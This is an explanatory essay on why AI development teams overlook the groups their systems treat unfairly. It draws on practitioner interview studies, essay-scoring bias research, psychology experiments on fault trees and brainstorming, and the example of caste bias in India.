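# Why AI teams fail to foresee which groups their systems will treat unfairly, and how

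## What a team has to foresee, and how often it fails

An AI application can work well on average and still fail a particular group. The team that builds it can look for such failures before release, but normally looks only where it expects them. Since the late 2010s, researchers in machine learning and human-computer interaction have studied how product teams decide which groups to check, and how often they learn from complaints or press reports after release that they overlooked a group.

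Suppose a team builds software that grades essays, in place of a human marker or alongside one. The team compares its grades with those of human markers for each sex and each ethnic group, finds no gap and releases the product, but overlooks whether the writer is a native speaker. This example comes from a technical director quoted anonymously in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019), who meant it as an illustration and did not describe a product that had failed this way. In the director's experience, people usually start with ethnicity and gender, although the groups worth checking depend on what the product does.

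Later tests suggest the worry was sound. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, used a language model fine-tuned on 480 essays to score 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The writers had 11 different first languages, and the testing company had sorted their essays into low, medium and high proficiency. Within every band, the model gave higher scores to writers with a European first language than to writers with an East Asian one, and the make-up of the fine-tuning essays did not account for the gap. Three bands are coarse, so some of the gap could reflect real differences in skill within a band. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), a language model made larger scoring errors for non-native speakers when it correctly identified them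 as non-native. The effect varied between sets of essays and was reversed in one. Gender made no significant difference across all the sets combined, so a team that checked only for gender would have found little to worry about.

### Groups, harms and the people who bear them

A *sub-population* is any group of people who are affected by a system and share a trait, such as non-native speakers, whether or not the law protects that trait. The definition includes unprotected traits because engineers' lists tend to resemble legal ones. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) gives race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, marital status and social status as examples of sensitive attributes. It does not list first language, which may matter more than any of these for an essay scorer. An *intersectional group*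 is defined by two or more traits together, such as older women who are not native speakers. An *affected group* is a sub-population that a given system treats worse or harms, and its members may never have used the system.

Unfairness takes several forms, and a team can have the right group in mind but test for the wrong form. An *allocation harm* is the unfair denial of an opportunity or resource. *Fairlearn* (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023), which describes an open-source toolkit for testing fairness, gives the example of a system that recommended patients for high-risk care management programmes and was less likely to select Black patients than white patients of similar health. An essay scorer does this kind of harm if an unfairly low grade denies someone a university place. A *quality-of-service harm* occurs when a system works less well for one group than for another, as when image-recognition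 software makes more errors with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Non-native writers would suffer this harm if the scorer's grades differed more from human markers' grades for them than for native writers, even if the errors didn't lower their average grade.

A *representational harm* arises when a system demeans, stereotypes or erases a group in what it shows or says. A product manager for web search told Holstein and colleagues about an image search for "CEO" that returned mostly white men. A scorer that also writes feedback could cause similar harm by describing an ordinary feature of Nigerian English as carelessness, and comparing grades would not reveal it. Several interviewees had searched the research literature for ways to measure fairness and found that much of it concerned allocation, while teams working on search, chatbots and image captions often faced problems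 of representation.

A *stakeholder* is anyone who uses a system or is affected by it. Direct stakeholders use the system or are affected immediately by its use, like the teacher who runs an essay scorer and the student who gets the grade. Indirect stakeholders are affected through other people. If teachers begin to drill the style that earns high marks, for example, pupils whose essays the software never scores will feel the effect too. People who don't use a system are easy to forget, and recorded incidents suggest they are often the ones harmed. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) distinguishes people and organisations that deliberately interact with a generative system from those that don't, and most of the incidents in its dataset harmed the second group. That finding depends partly on which harms people reported.

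The standard check for unequal performance is *disaggregated evaluation*, measuring a system's performance separately for each group instead of as one average. It can miss a gap if the team compares the wrong groups. In an invented example, a system scores 1,000 essays, 900 by native speakers and 100 by non-native speakers. It misgrades 45 of the native speakers' essays (5%) and 25 of the non-native speakers' essays (25%), so its overall error rate is 7%. If women wrote half of the essays in each language group, the error rate is also 7% for both women and men. A comparison by ethnicity would show the gap only to the extent that ethnicity and first language are correlated, and even then it would suggest the wrong cause.

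In the toolkit that Weerts and colleagues describe, the user supplies the correct answers, the system's predictions and a column of group labels, and the software calculates the chosen measure for each group. Somebody must first think of which groups to label. That step is *harm anticipation*, the attempt to list before release who a system could harm and how. Some organisations do this as part of an *impact assessment*, a structured document or process that records a system's possible effects, who bears them and what the organisation will do about them. Harm anticipation draws on *domain knowledge*, meaning knowledge of the field, place or culture in which people will use the system.

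Trying to anticipate problems sometimes works. One image-captioning team in Holstein and colleagues' interviews would discuss possible problems and then try to build a test set that could catch them. A developer credited the test set with revealing that the software often labelled female doctors as nurses. The team traced this gender bias to an imbalance in the training data and eventually replaced both labels with "healthcare professional".

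### What counts as a blind spot

A *blind spot* is a group or form of unfairness that the team never considered, though someone with different knowledge could have named it beforehand. The definition excludes surprises that nobody could have foreseen, since no team could be expected to do better. It also excludes failures to protect groups the team had considered, some of which more knowledge would not have prevented.

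Knowing about a group but ranking it low is different from failing to foresee it. The essay-scoring team might have discussed non-native speakers but dropped the test to meet a deadline. For *Pragmatic Fairness*, Smith, Burke and Fiesler (2025) interviewed 21 specialists about how such business constraints shape fairness evaluation in industry. A longer list of groups would not help a team that already lacks the time to test every group on its list.

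Some teams know which groups they are worried about but lack the data to measure how their systems treat them. Many teams that Holstein and colleagues interviewed could obtain demographic information only at a coarse level, such as a region or an organisation, or not at all. School rules and privacy law in the United States typically prevent companies from collecting it about individual pupils. One interviewee pointed out that even good figures for a whole school can mislead if only its gifted pupils or only its remedial pupils use the product. A team working on automated hiring built a tool that guessed people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, then decided against using it.

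Lastly, some harms are impossible to foresee. Suppose that a year after the scorer's release, one region adopts a spelling reform and its pupils begin to lose marks. If nobody had planned the reform when the scorer was released, no linguist or teacher could have warned the team, though monitoring after release might catch the problem early.

The boundaries are less clear in practice. Suppose one engineer on the essay-scoring team grew up speaking Korean, wonders privately how the product will treat writers like her, and says nothing. This still seems to be a blind spot of the team, because nobody can test for a worry she keeps to herself. If she had spoken up and her manager had postponed the matter, non-native speakers would have been a known group that was ranked low, but the released product would be the same. Outsiders who find a failure in a finished system usually can't tell which of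 these happened, so even many published cases of biased software are poor evidence of how often teams fail to think of a group.

A team could miss the gap that Gayed found even if it added a column for native and non-native speakers. It might find no difference between those two groups and still miss the difference between Korean and German speakers, who are all in the non-native group. It is more useful to count a finer division like this as a blind spot only if somebody had a reason, at the time, to expect that it would matter. Otherwise every team would be blind to countless groups, because any group can be divided further. Dividing people by 11 first languages, two sexes and five age bands already makes 110 cells. Language teachers know that speakers of different languages make different mistakes in English, so overlooking first language counts as a blind spot.

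Hindsight is the main difficulty in judging whether a team could have foreseen a bias. A product manager for web search told Holstein and colleagues that the team had stumbled on many strange, unexpected biases. The team's surprise does not show that these biases were unforeseeable, because people with a different background might have expected them. Asking experts afterwards does not help either, because a harm that has already happened tends to look predictable. Better evidence would date from before the release, such as a published finding or a complaint about a similar product. If there is none, people with the relevant background could be asked to name the groups at risk without being told what went wrong.

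### The study that named the problem

Holstein and colleagues, one researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and four at Microsoft Research, conducted what they call the first systematic investigation of what commercial product teams need to build fairer systems. They interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 teams at 10 major companies and identified several themes, including blind spots. They then surveyed 267 people to see how widely the main themes held.

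The researchers held the interviews in two rounds. In the first, six product managers spoke for half an hour each about whether their teams discussed fairness. The researchers deliberately left the word undefined, and some managers realised only during the follow-up questions that they had relevant experiences. The other 29 interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered each stage of development, from data collection to repair. Interviewees recalled a critical episode and then imagined going back to it with an oracle that would answer any question. This was meant to keep them from considering only help that they believed already existed.

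Most interviewees said they needed help identifying which sub-populations to consider for a given kind of application. Their teams often first heard of serious problems from customers or, worse, from the press. A software engineer in image classification described the method as releasing the model and waiting to see whether "someone raises hell online". Several teams met to imagine everything that could go wrong, and a few asked about fairness in job interviews to find recruits who were good at spotting bias. These meetings could draw only on what the people in the room knew. One developer could not fix a system that misidentified celebrities from Taiwan, because nobody on the team knew their faces. User studies were limited too. A researcher working on chatbots got eight or ten participants at a time and acknowledged that they could not represent everybody.

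The survey quantified these themes. Many of its questions went to only some respondents, depending on their earlier answers, so the percentages mean little without the number of people asked. The last column of the table converts the published figures into shares of all 267 respondents.

| Answer | Share of the sample that received the question | Share of those giving this answer | Share of all respondents |
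|---|---|---|---|
| Help identifying relevant sub-populations would be at least "very" useful | 80% | 62% | about 50% |
| Tools for pooling knowledge between teams would be at least "very" useful | 71% | 67% | about 48% |
| It is at least "very" accurate that teams often find serious issues only after deployment | no subset reported | 51% | 51% |
| The team has found possible fairness issues in its products | 63% | 49% | about 31% |
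| The team has found none, but the respondent suspects undetected ones | 32% (those whose teams had found none) | 80% | about 26% |

The 80% figure is thus based on roughly 86 people, about 69 of whom suspected undetected issues. A smaller majority, 55%, thought such issues "probably" or "definitely" existed.

The 51% may also reflect a weaker claim than the one in the earlier paper. Oldfield (2023), in *Technical challenges and perception*, put the same questions to a new sample, and one item in the published comparison is about learning of issues through user feedback once the system is in use. If the 51% comes from this item, respondents agreed that teams learn about issues from users, which doesn't mean that teams find their serious issues only that way.

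The way participants were recruited limits what can be inferred from the interviews and the survey. To find interviewees, Holstein and colleagues searched for news stories about biased products and contacted members of the teams responsible. They also wrote to people they knew at more than 30 companies, and asked everyone to pass the invitation on, a method known as snowball sampling. They distributed the survey through contacts at more than 40 companies, social media and online forums. Many contacts declined to be interviewed, some for fear that their company's name would reach the press. The researchers warn that they may have reached people unusually motivated to work on fairness. The sample could overstate or understate how often teams fail. Teams that had already faced public criticism had missed something, so including them could make failure look more common than it is. But motivated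 people look harder for problems, and if they still overlook groups, less interested teams probably overlook more.

Self-reports from 35 people can show that some capable teams at large companies learn of affected groups from angry customers, and how this looks to the teams. They are poor evidence of how often it happens, because a team can't report affected groups it still hasn't noticed. The 80% figure measures suspicion, and an honest engineer might suspect undetected faults in any complex product.

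The demand for help is also easy to overrate. Respondents rated a long series of possible tools, and between 52% and 71% found each one at least "very" useful. Help with sub-populations was in the middle, at 62%. Respondents didn't have to choose between the tools or pay for one. The figure shows that practitioners would welcome such help, but it doesn't show that they wanted it more than the other tools.

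### Whether practice has changed

Oldfield made the only direct comparison with the 2019 survey, but it is weak because only 21 of the more than 2,000 people invited replied. About the same share as in 2019 wanted tools for identifying which subgroups to consider, while a smaller share said they learned of issues from users after deployment. Of the 21, 45% said their teams prioritised fairness, compared with 21% in 2019 who said their teams did so "a lot" or "a great deal". One person's answer shifts the result by almost five percentage points, and even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 21 points in each direction. Oldfield ran no statistical tests and says the answers are not generally applicable. Some practitioners avoided the survey because their answers might have made their company look bad.

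*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of industry practice published up to August 2025. In the studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had never thought of fairness as relevant to their work, and those who found a bias sometimes did so by chance. In studies from 2023 onwards, more practitioners described established testing procedures inside their companies. Some studies from 2024 and 2025 reported teams that considered effects on marginalised communities while still deciding what problem the system should solve. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they also perceived a shift towards taking ethics seriously.

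There is reason to believe in this change, although one of the surveys that Deng and colleagues cite for it is Oldfield's, which had 21 respondents. More testing does not necessarily reduce blind spots, because a company can run a disaggregated evaluation before every release and use the same two columns each time. More than 120 of the reviewed papers report that even people responsible for this work often lack the expertise and training to do it well. Generative AI has made the task harder. The builders of an essay scorer know that their system will judge people who write essays, but a general-purpose model can produce an enormous range of outputs, and it is often unclear whom they affect.

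The research has gaps. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews as their main method, only two ran controlled experiments, and nine included participants from Asia. None of the trends the review describes is based on a count of the groups that teams failed to consider, before or after 2023.

More recent interviews are consistent with greater awareness and uneven practice. Boufaied and colleagues spoke to 26 practitioners whose projects spanned 23 countries, most of them in teams of four to twelve people. The interviewees could discuss fairness with some nuance, but they applied it inconsistently and often gave it lower priority than model performance, deadlines and missing features. They traced many early concerns to unbalanced data and gaps in coverage. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos, 2025) examined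 65 documents from outside academic journals, such as blog posts, reports and technical articles, and found unfairness frequently linked to unrepresentative data, alongside model design, human judgement and poor evaluation. However, "unrepresentative data" could describe either a team that wanted essays from non-native speakers and could not get them or a team that never thought to look for them.

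*Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (de Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola, 2026) provides the most detailed recent look inside a company. In programming, a "code smell" is a feature of a program, such as duplicated code, that is not an error but suggests trouble later. The researchers looked for equivalent warning signs of unfairness. They studied four projects at a software company of about 1,200 people headquartered in Brazil: a translator for Brazilian Sign Language, an industrial simulation for an oil and gas company, a trial of language models in education, and a robot that applies lipstick for people with motor or visual impairments. In June and early July 2024 they gathered accounts from 25 professionals, mostly in interviews of 17 to 35 minutes. They also followed two of the company's internal discussion groups and read testing documents from one project.

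They identified six "bias smells". Four are technical: training on a simplified version of the real setting, unbalanced datasets, measures that hide differences between groups, and improvised testing. The two that concern people are too little attention to the diversity of users and a team whose members resemble one another. As an example of a misleading measure, one participant described a model that is 90% accurate overall but misclassifies an entire class. Others described shortcuts in image data, such as photographing people against a plain background that contrasts with their skin and clothing, or converting everything to black and white.

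Many of these accounts do not fit the definition of a blind spot. The participant who mentioned the plain background knew that the system would fail in a crowded shopping mall "for now", and the one who mentioned black-and-white images expected that they could cause problems later. These are known weaknesses that the team put off. Inattention to the diversity of users comes closest to a true blind spot. One participant recalled realizing, during a first real encounter with AI, the need to know the audience and the differences within it. Another noted that if nobody tests for inclusion, a team can easily overlook a missing field for social identification on a form.

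The list may still help a team catch problems early, because it directs attention to decisions that people can see while they are making them. The evidence behind it is modest. The projects were a convenience sample from one company, and de Souza Santos and colleagues call their categories preliminary. The interviewers defined algorithmic bias for the participants, read out eight types of it and asked about each, which may have shaped the answers. A smell does not show that a system is unfair, and the researchers did not test whether projects with more smells led to worse treatment of any group.

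## Why people stop listing possible harms too early

A team listing the groups its software might treat unfairly cannot know when the list is complete, and its members tend to stop when nothing more comes to mind. Psychologists have studied for decades how reliably running out of ideas indicates a complete list, but almost none of their experiments involved AI teams. Participants explained why cars fail to start, guessed their partners' opinions or suggested ways to reduce unemployment. The results apply to fairness work only by analogy, and the analogy is closer for some experiments than for others.

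### Missing branches

A *fault tree* is a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when a fault tree is incomplete, in an experiment published in 1978 and described in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). The full version of their tree, for a car that won't start, had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh category for all other problems.

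Ninety-three college students saw the full tree. Another 29 saw a version without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. All estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each category. The instructions warned that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility.

Students who noticed the missing branches should have moved their share into "all other problems". The full-tree group attributed 39% of failures to starting, ignition and mischief and 7.8% to other problems, so without those three branches "other" should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14%. The table compares two benchmarks with the answers of the students and of professional mechanics who did the same task. Under the "complete neglect" benchmark, people act as if the missing causes did not exist and scale up the remaining shares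 to total 100%.

| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | "Other" under complete neglect | "Other" as estimated | "Other" if fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | starting, ignition, mischief | 12.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel, engine | 16.7% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | starting, ignition, mischief | 9.7% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The first group almost completely neglected the three missing branches. Its estimate for the battery, for example, was 43.2%, exactly the figure you get by deleting those branches from the full-tree answers and rescaling the rest. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures of any kind to be less likely. If lists of harms work the same way, a short list leads teams to overlook the groups it omits and also makes the whole product seem safer.

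The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. They did slightly better than that description suggests, making about a third of the full adjustment. Only 13 mechanics judged the full tree and 16 the shortened one, so the difference could be due to chance. But in a later experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were also less biased, although they too failed to adjust completely.

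Some of the effect may be reasonable trust in the diagram more than a lapse of imagination. A diagram of car trouble would normally include the battery, so a participant who sees no battery branch might conclude that batteries rarely matter. Engineers whose company gives them a fairness checklist with columns for sex and ethnicity are in much the same position. They could leave out first language because they trust the checklist to be complete or because they forget it, and the result would be the same. The experiment is a weaker guide to teams that start without a checklist.

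### Lists that people write themselves

In *Hypothesis generation in an automobile malfunction inference task*, Mehle asked experts and novices to think aloud while working out what was wrong with a car, and then to estimate the probabilities of the sets of explanations they had come up with. Both groups had difficulty producing complete sets and were overconfident about the sets they had.

Many professions depend on this early step, including medicine, auditing and the detection of faults in nuclear power plants, according to *Memory Constraints on Hypothesis Generation and Decision Making* (Thomas, Dougherty and Buttaccio, 2014). Since people draw the candidates from memory, the order in which candidates come to mind strongly affects which ones make the list. Nine experiments with 3,972 US residents, reported in *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value*,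 indicate that the first few options come from "cached" values, which are stored estimates of how good an option is and take little effort to use. If engineers think of groups in the same way, they will start with the traits that mattered on earlier products. That would fit the technical director's remark to Holstein and colleagues that people usually begin with ethnicity and gender. But the experiments dealt with choosing actions, and naming people at risk may work differently.

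News coverage may also affect what comes to mind. Slovic and colleagues asked students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, how many Americans died each year from 41 causes. They estimated about 5,600 deaths from homicide and 1,500 from diabetes, although diabetes killed twice as many people as homicide. Two newspapers on opposite coasts had almost the same bias, and over the months sampled they reported 486 deaths from homicide and one from diabetes. Even after allowing for true frequency, estimates and coverage were strongly correlated (0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other). The researchers point out that readers may also influence coverage, because editors may print what readers already care about. By analogy, years of reporting on face recognition and skin colour could make an engineer think quickly of skin colour but no sooner of first language, although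 these studies didn't test that.

This would matter little if people kept listing harms until they ran out of less obvious ones. Lucas and Nordgren (2015) argue that people generally underestimate how much they would gain by persisting with a creative task. Thinking of new ideas takes effort, so people expect further ones to be hard to find. On this account, a team that stops after 20 minutes has noticed the work getting harder and takes this as a sign that little is left to find.

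The closest evidence from AI concerns researchers, not product teams. In 2020 NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, required authors to add a statement on the broader impact of their work, including harmful uses and the consequences of failure. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, read the statements in 35 accepted papers. Some researchers took "benefits" to mean benefits to companies or governments and discussed harm only in connection with war or mass disaster. According to one statement, failure of the method would confuse engineers but have no negative ethical or social consequences. Some papers did better, including one that considered the people who earn money by labelling data.

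Boyarskaya and colleagues borrow the phrase "failures of imagination" from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke and conjecture that such failures are the cause. They do not report how many of the 35 statements had each fault. A researcher who writes a paragraph because the conference requires one may also leave out harms that she did think of.

### Taking oneself as the typical user

Designers who know little about their users can treat their own tastes, skills and reactions as those of the typical user, a habit the sociologist Madeleine Akrich called the "I-methodology". *Configuring the User as Everybody* (2004), by Nelly Oudshoorn, Els Rommes and Marcelle Stienstra, describes this habit in the design of two electronic communication networks, one public and one commercial. Both projects aimed to serve everyone, but the designers relied heavily on their own preferences, and the networks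 ended up suiting people who resembled them, mostly men who were comfortable with computers. These cases show how this can happen, but two are too few to show how common it is.

The habit probably survives because it often works. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) cites an earlier experiment in which married people would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately if they had assumed that their spouse agreed with them. Similarly, an engineer who tries an essay scorer on her own writing learns something about how it treats people who write as she does. But the mistakes affect users who differ from her, and she can't tell from her own experience who they are. Considering someone else's point of view also takes time and attention, so a team under deadline pressure is more likely to fall back on its own.

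Imagining being somebody else is an obvious remedy that may not help. Eyal and colleagues ran 25 experiments with tasks such as reading emotions from faces, spotting fake smiles and predicting a partner's preferences. Telling participants to put themselves in the other person's shoes produced no consistent improvement, and overall it seemed to make them slightly less accurate. They relied less on their own views, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate. Beforehand, the researchers had described tests of social understanding to 336 people, and about 68% predicted that the instruction would improve performance.

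The last experiment compared imagining with asking. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted how the other would respond to 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Some predictors could use any strategy they liked. Others first spent about five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's perspective. A third group spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

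Predictors who chose their own strategy got an average of 4.9 answers exactly right. Those who imagined their partner's day got 4.0, and those who asked about every statement got 8.6. The drop from 4.9 to 4.0 could be chance, though the imaginers did significantly worse on one of the two other measures of accuracy. Everyone was far too confident. The imaginers thought they had 13.5 answers right and the askers 14.8, so the askers did not realise how much asking had helped. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of research on judging other minds, similarly concludes that imagining another's viewpoint improves accuracy only in very specific circumstances, and that the most widely effective method is to get the information from the person.

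Asking also has limits. People who asked about half of the statements improved only on that half, which is to be expected because the questionnaire's items were deliberately unrelated. A team that asks Korean-speaking pupils whether an essay scorer's feedback is polite may learn nothing about their grades.

The analogy with blind spots is also imperfect, because every participant knew whose opinions to predict, whereas a team with a blind spot has not yet thought of the person. Imagining a series of different users might still help a team name more groups, but these experiments did not test that. They are better evidence about what helps after a team has identified a group. Once it has thought of non-native speakers, for example, it will probably learn more by asking some of them than by imagining how they feel.

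### Why meetings produce shorter lists

Several teams that Holstein and colleagues interviewed held meetings to imagine everything that could go wrong. The idea that people think more productively together owes much to Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming in the 1950s. He asked groups to aim for quantity, welcome wild ideas, build on one another's suggestions and avoid criticism. He claimed that under these rules the average person could think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

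Researchers test how talking together affects the number of ideas people produce by comparing a group that talks with a "nominal group" of the same size, whose members work alone. They merge the nominal group's lists and count duplicates once. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) collected 22 such comparisons. The nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them. There was no difference in the other four, which all used groups of two.

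Diehl and Stroebe then ran four experiments to find out why. One possibility was that people in groups leave the work to others. To test this, the researchers told some of 48 schoolboys that their ideas would be assessed individually, and told the rest that their ideas would be pooled and judged together. Individual assessment increased output but did not close the gap between groups and boys working alone. Groups of four produced 32 different ideas on average, and four boys working alone produced 84.

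Fear of being judged was another possible reason for the difference between groups and individuals. Thirty-six psychology students worked alone, and some were led to believe that judges were listening or that other students would later watch a recording. Those students produced about 26 ideas per topic, compared with 47 for students with no such audience. People listing harms may hold back for the same reason, since suggesting that a product may fail a certain group can feel risky in front of colleagues. The fear reduced output even on uncontroversial topics, although the researchers had expected it to matter more for controversial ones, such as reducing the number of foreign workers in Germany. When a further experiment with 64 students varied both fear and group work, the difference between groups and individuals remained large.

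The remaining explanation was that only one member of a group can talk at a time. Diehl and Stroebe call the resulting loss *production blocking*. In the last experiment, 60 students in sets of four spent 15 minutes suggesting ways to reduce unemployment. In three of the five arrangements, they sat in separate rooms with coloured lights that showed when somebody was speaking.

| Arrangement | Had to wait for a turn | Could hear the others | Different ideas per four people |
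|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary group | yes | yes | 56 |
| Separate rooms, with earphones | yes | yes | 38 |
| Separate rooms, without earphones | yes | no | 46 |
| Separate rooms, told to ignore the lights | no | no | 103 |
| Ordinary individual work | no | no | 106 |

Waiting for a turn to speak roughly halved the number of ideas students produced, even when they could not hear anyone else. The groups still had time to speak, since talk filled only 73% of the session. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx proposed in *Production blocking and idea generation* that the delay between having an idea and saying it interferes with thinking of the next one. They tested this by imposing similar delays on individuals working at computers.

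Each figure in the table averages only three sets of students, but the general finding doesn't depend on them. A later review, *Why brainstorming in groups impairs creativity*, says there is overwhelming evidence that group brainstorming yields fewer ideas and fewer good ones. In the schoolboys' experiment, the average quality of ideas was about the same in groups and alone, and the boys working alone had more good ideas mainly because they had more ideas. Quantity matters a great deal in a list of possible harms, since a single missing group can be the one the system treats unfairly.

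Unlike four students in a laboratory, the members of an AI team may know quite different things, though they may not mention what only they know. A meeting also lets them argue about which harms are serious. Still, the experiments suggest an easy precaution: everyone writes a list alone before the meeting, and the team merges the lists. In a later review, Stroebe and Diehl found that even the most successful techniques for overcoming blocking had only raised group members to the level they would have reached alone. They suggest that people keep believing in group sessions because of an "illusion of group effectivity".

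### Possibilities without a probability

Philosophers of science have studied a more general form of this problem. Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, but this works only if the true theory is among the candidates. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of alternatives that the evidence of their time supported about equally well and that later scientists accepted. His main examples are the theories of heredity of Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann. He concluded that today's fundamental theories probably have *unconceived alternatives* too. Critics reply that past failures are a doubtful guide because there are now more scientists and they search more systematically.

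Similarly, a team that finds no gap by sex or ethnicity and calls its essay scorer fair has ruled out only the possibilities it listed. But the team is better placed than Darwin was, because someone with different knowledge could have told it what it missed. The scientific community of Darwin's time had not thought of the alternatives Stanford describes.

Decision theorists study a related condition called *unawareness*. In the standard theory, a person lists the possible states of the world, gives them probabilities that add up to 1, and chooses the action with the best expected result. Someone who thinks the scorer has a 10% chance of penalising non-native speakers is uncertain, while someone who has never thought of the possibility is unaware. The unaware person gives it no probability at all, not even zero, which would be a judgement that it cannot happen.

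In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed "reverse Bayesianism", a rule for revising probabilities when someone discovers a new possibility. The probabilities of the old possibilities all fall by the same proportion to make room for the new one, so the ratios between them stay the same. Suppose a driver blames the battery with probability 0.6 and the fuel system with probability 0.4, then learns that ignition faults exist and gives them 0.2. The old probabilities fall to 0.48 and 0.32, which is still a ratio of three to two. The 29 students who saw the first shortened fault tree did nearly the opposite. They raised the probabilities of the remaining causes in proportion, as if the missing causes had never existed. Reverse Bayesianism applies only after a discovery, so it can't be used to estimate beforehand how probable an undiscovered possibility is.

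This matters for a common method of managing risk, in which a team lists possible harms, rates each for likelihood and severity, and multiplies the two. If harm *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and severity *s*ᵢ, the total expected harm is the sum of all the products *p*ᵢ*s*ᵢ. Suppose the essay-scoring team lists three risks, with severity on a scale from 1 to 10:

- an outage during exams, 0.20 × 3 = 0.60
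- a leak of pupils' essays, 0.02 × 9 = 0.18
- lower grades for an ethnic minority, 0.05 × 8 = 0.40

The harms on the list total 1.18. If unfairly low grades for non-native speakers had a probability of 0.5 and a severity of 8, they would add 4.0, more than three times that total. Leaving this harm off the list counts it as zero, and the team cannot discover the error by refining the three ratings it has. Those ratings may also be poor. When people in one study by Slovic and colleagues gave odds of 100 to 1 that they had picked the more common of two causes of death, they were right only 73% of the time. Colleagues can at least dispute a poor rating, because they can see it.

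The team could add a row for harms it has not thought of. It could give that row a probability, but nobody can say how severe those harms would be or which precaution would help, and the fault-tree results suggest that people will set the probability too low. A company with a record of earlier products could estimate it better by counting how many of the serious problems that surfaced after release had been on the list beforehand. If four out of ten were missing, a low probability would be hard to defend. Even this count would leave out problems that nobody has noticed yet.

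### When nobody could have known

A team that missed a group may answer that the early effects of a technology are unknowable. This objection is associated with David Collingridge, who wrote about the social control of technology around 1980. In a passage that Boyarskaya and colleagues quote, he describes what is now known as the *Collingridge dilemma*: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", but once the need is apparent, change has become expensive and slow.

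The objection is strong when the harm depends on what other people do later. Boyarskaya and colleagues give the example of general-purpose software that classifies the sentiment of a text. Developers first built it to assess product reviews, and others later used it to predict suicidal intent. It would be unreasonable to expect the original developers to have tested for every group that such a use might fail.

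The argument that harms can't be predicted is much weaker when the fault is already in the system at release. If an essay scorer gives unfairly low grades to writers whose first language is East Asian, it does so before any school buys it. To detect this, the team needs some essays, trustworthy human grades and a record of each writer's first language. It may have trouble getting this data, but it doesn't need to predict the future.

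Other cases lie in between. Before release, nobody could predict how many teachers would start drilling the style that the software marks highly, but any experienced teacher could have said that exams influence what schools teach. Because of the dilemma, the team could not have known how large the effect would be, but it had little excuse for leaving the effect off its list.

Collingridge advised favouring technologies that remain easy to correct. Software is fairly easy to correct, since a company can usually replace a model more cheaply than a city can move a motorway. But the correction may come too late for a pupil who has already lost a university place.

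Boyarskaya and colleagues warn that admitting uncertainty about harms can become a pitfall. One conference paper they read said its impact was hard to determine because the work was mainly theoretical. That may be fair for a theorem, but a company that sells an essay scorer to schools knows much more about who will be affected, including that some pupils speak another language at home.

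## Knowing the field and the place where the system is used

If every member of a team writes a list of possible harms before the first meeting, the merged list will still omit any group that none of them knows about. On one view, general knowledge of fairness cannot make up for this, because the team also needs domain knowledge. The argument runs as follows:

1. Which groups matter depends on what the system does and where people use it.
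2. The people who know this are mostly those who work or live there.
3. Development teams often include no such people.
4. Teams will therefore often test the wrong groups.

### Caste, a trait missing from the usual list

Caste is a hereditary ranking of social groups, found mainly in South Asia, that still influences whom people marry and what work they do. Brahmins traditionally stand at the top, and Dalits, whom others used to call "untouchables", at the bottom. For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 36 researchers, activists and other experts who had worked with marginalised communities or on social justice for 10 to 30 years. They argue that fairness research took its list of groups largely from American public debate, which centres on race and gender. Of 138 papers that the field's main conference published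 in 2019 and 2020, only one dealt with a non-Western country in any depth.

A team that adds "caste" to a checklist also has to know what reveals a person's caste. Surnames, occupations and neighbourhoods can all do so, but what they reveal varies from place to place. American postcodes often separate social groups because of past segregation, whereas many Indian postcodes contain both slums and expensive houses. Signs of wealth vary too. One interviewee said that a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai but marks its owner as the richest person in a village. Local knowledge also matters when choosing training data. The makers of a face-recognition service for police stations in eight Indian states tried to reduce bias by retraining a Western model on Indian faces, but they used photographs of film stars, who are overwhelmingly light-skinned and so unrepresentative.

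Language models have since made it easier to test for caste bias. In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. Culturally dominant castes and religions appeared far more often than their share of the population would predict, and asking for "a different story" only sometimes reduced this imbalance.

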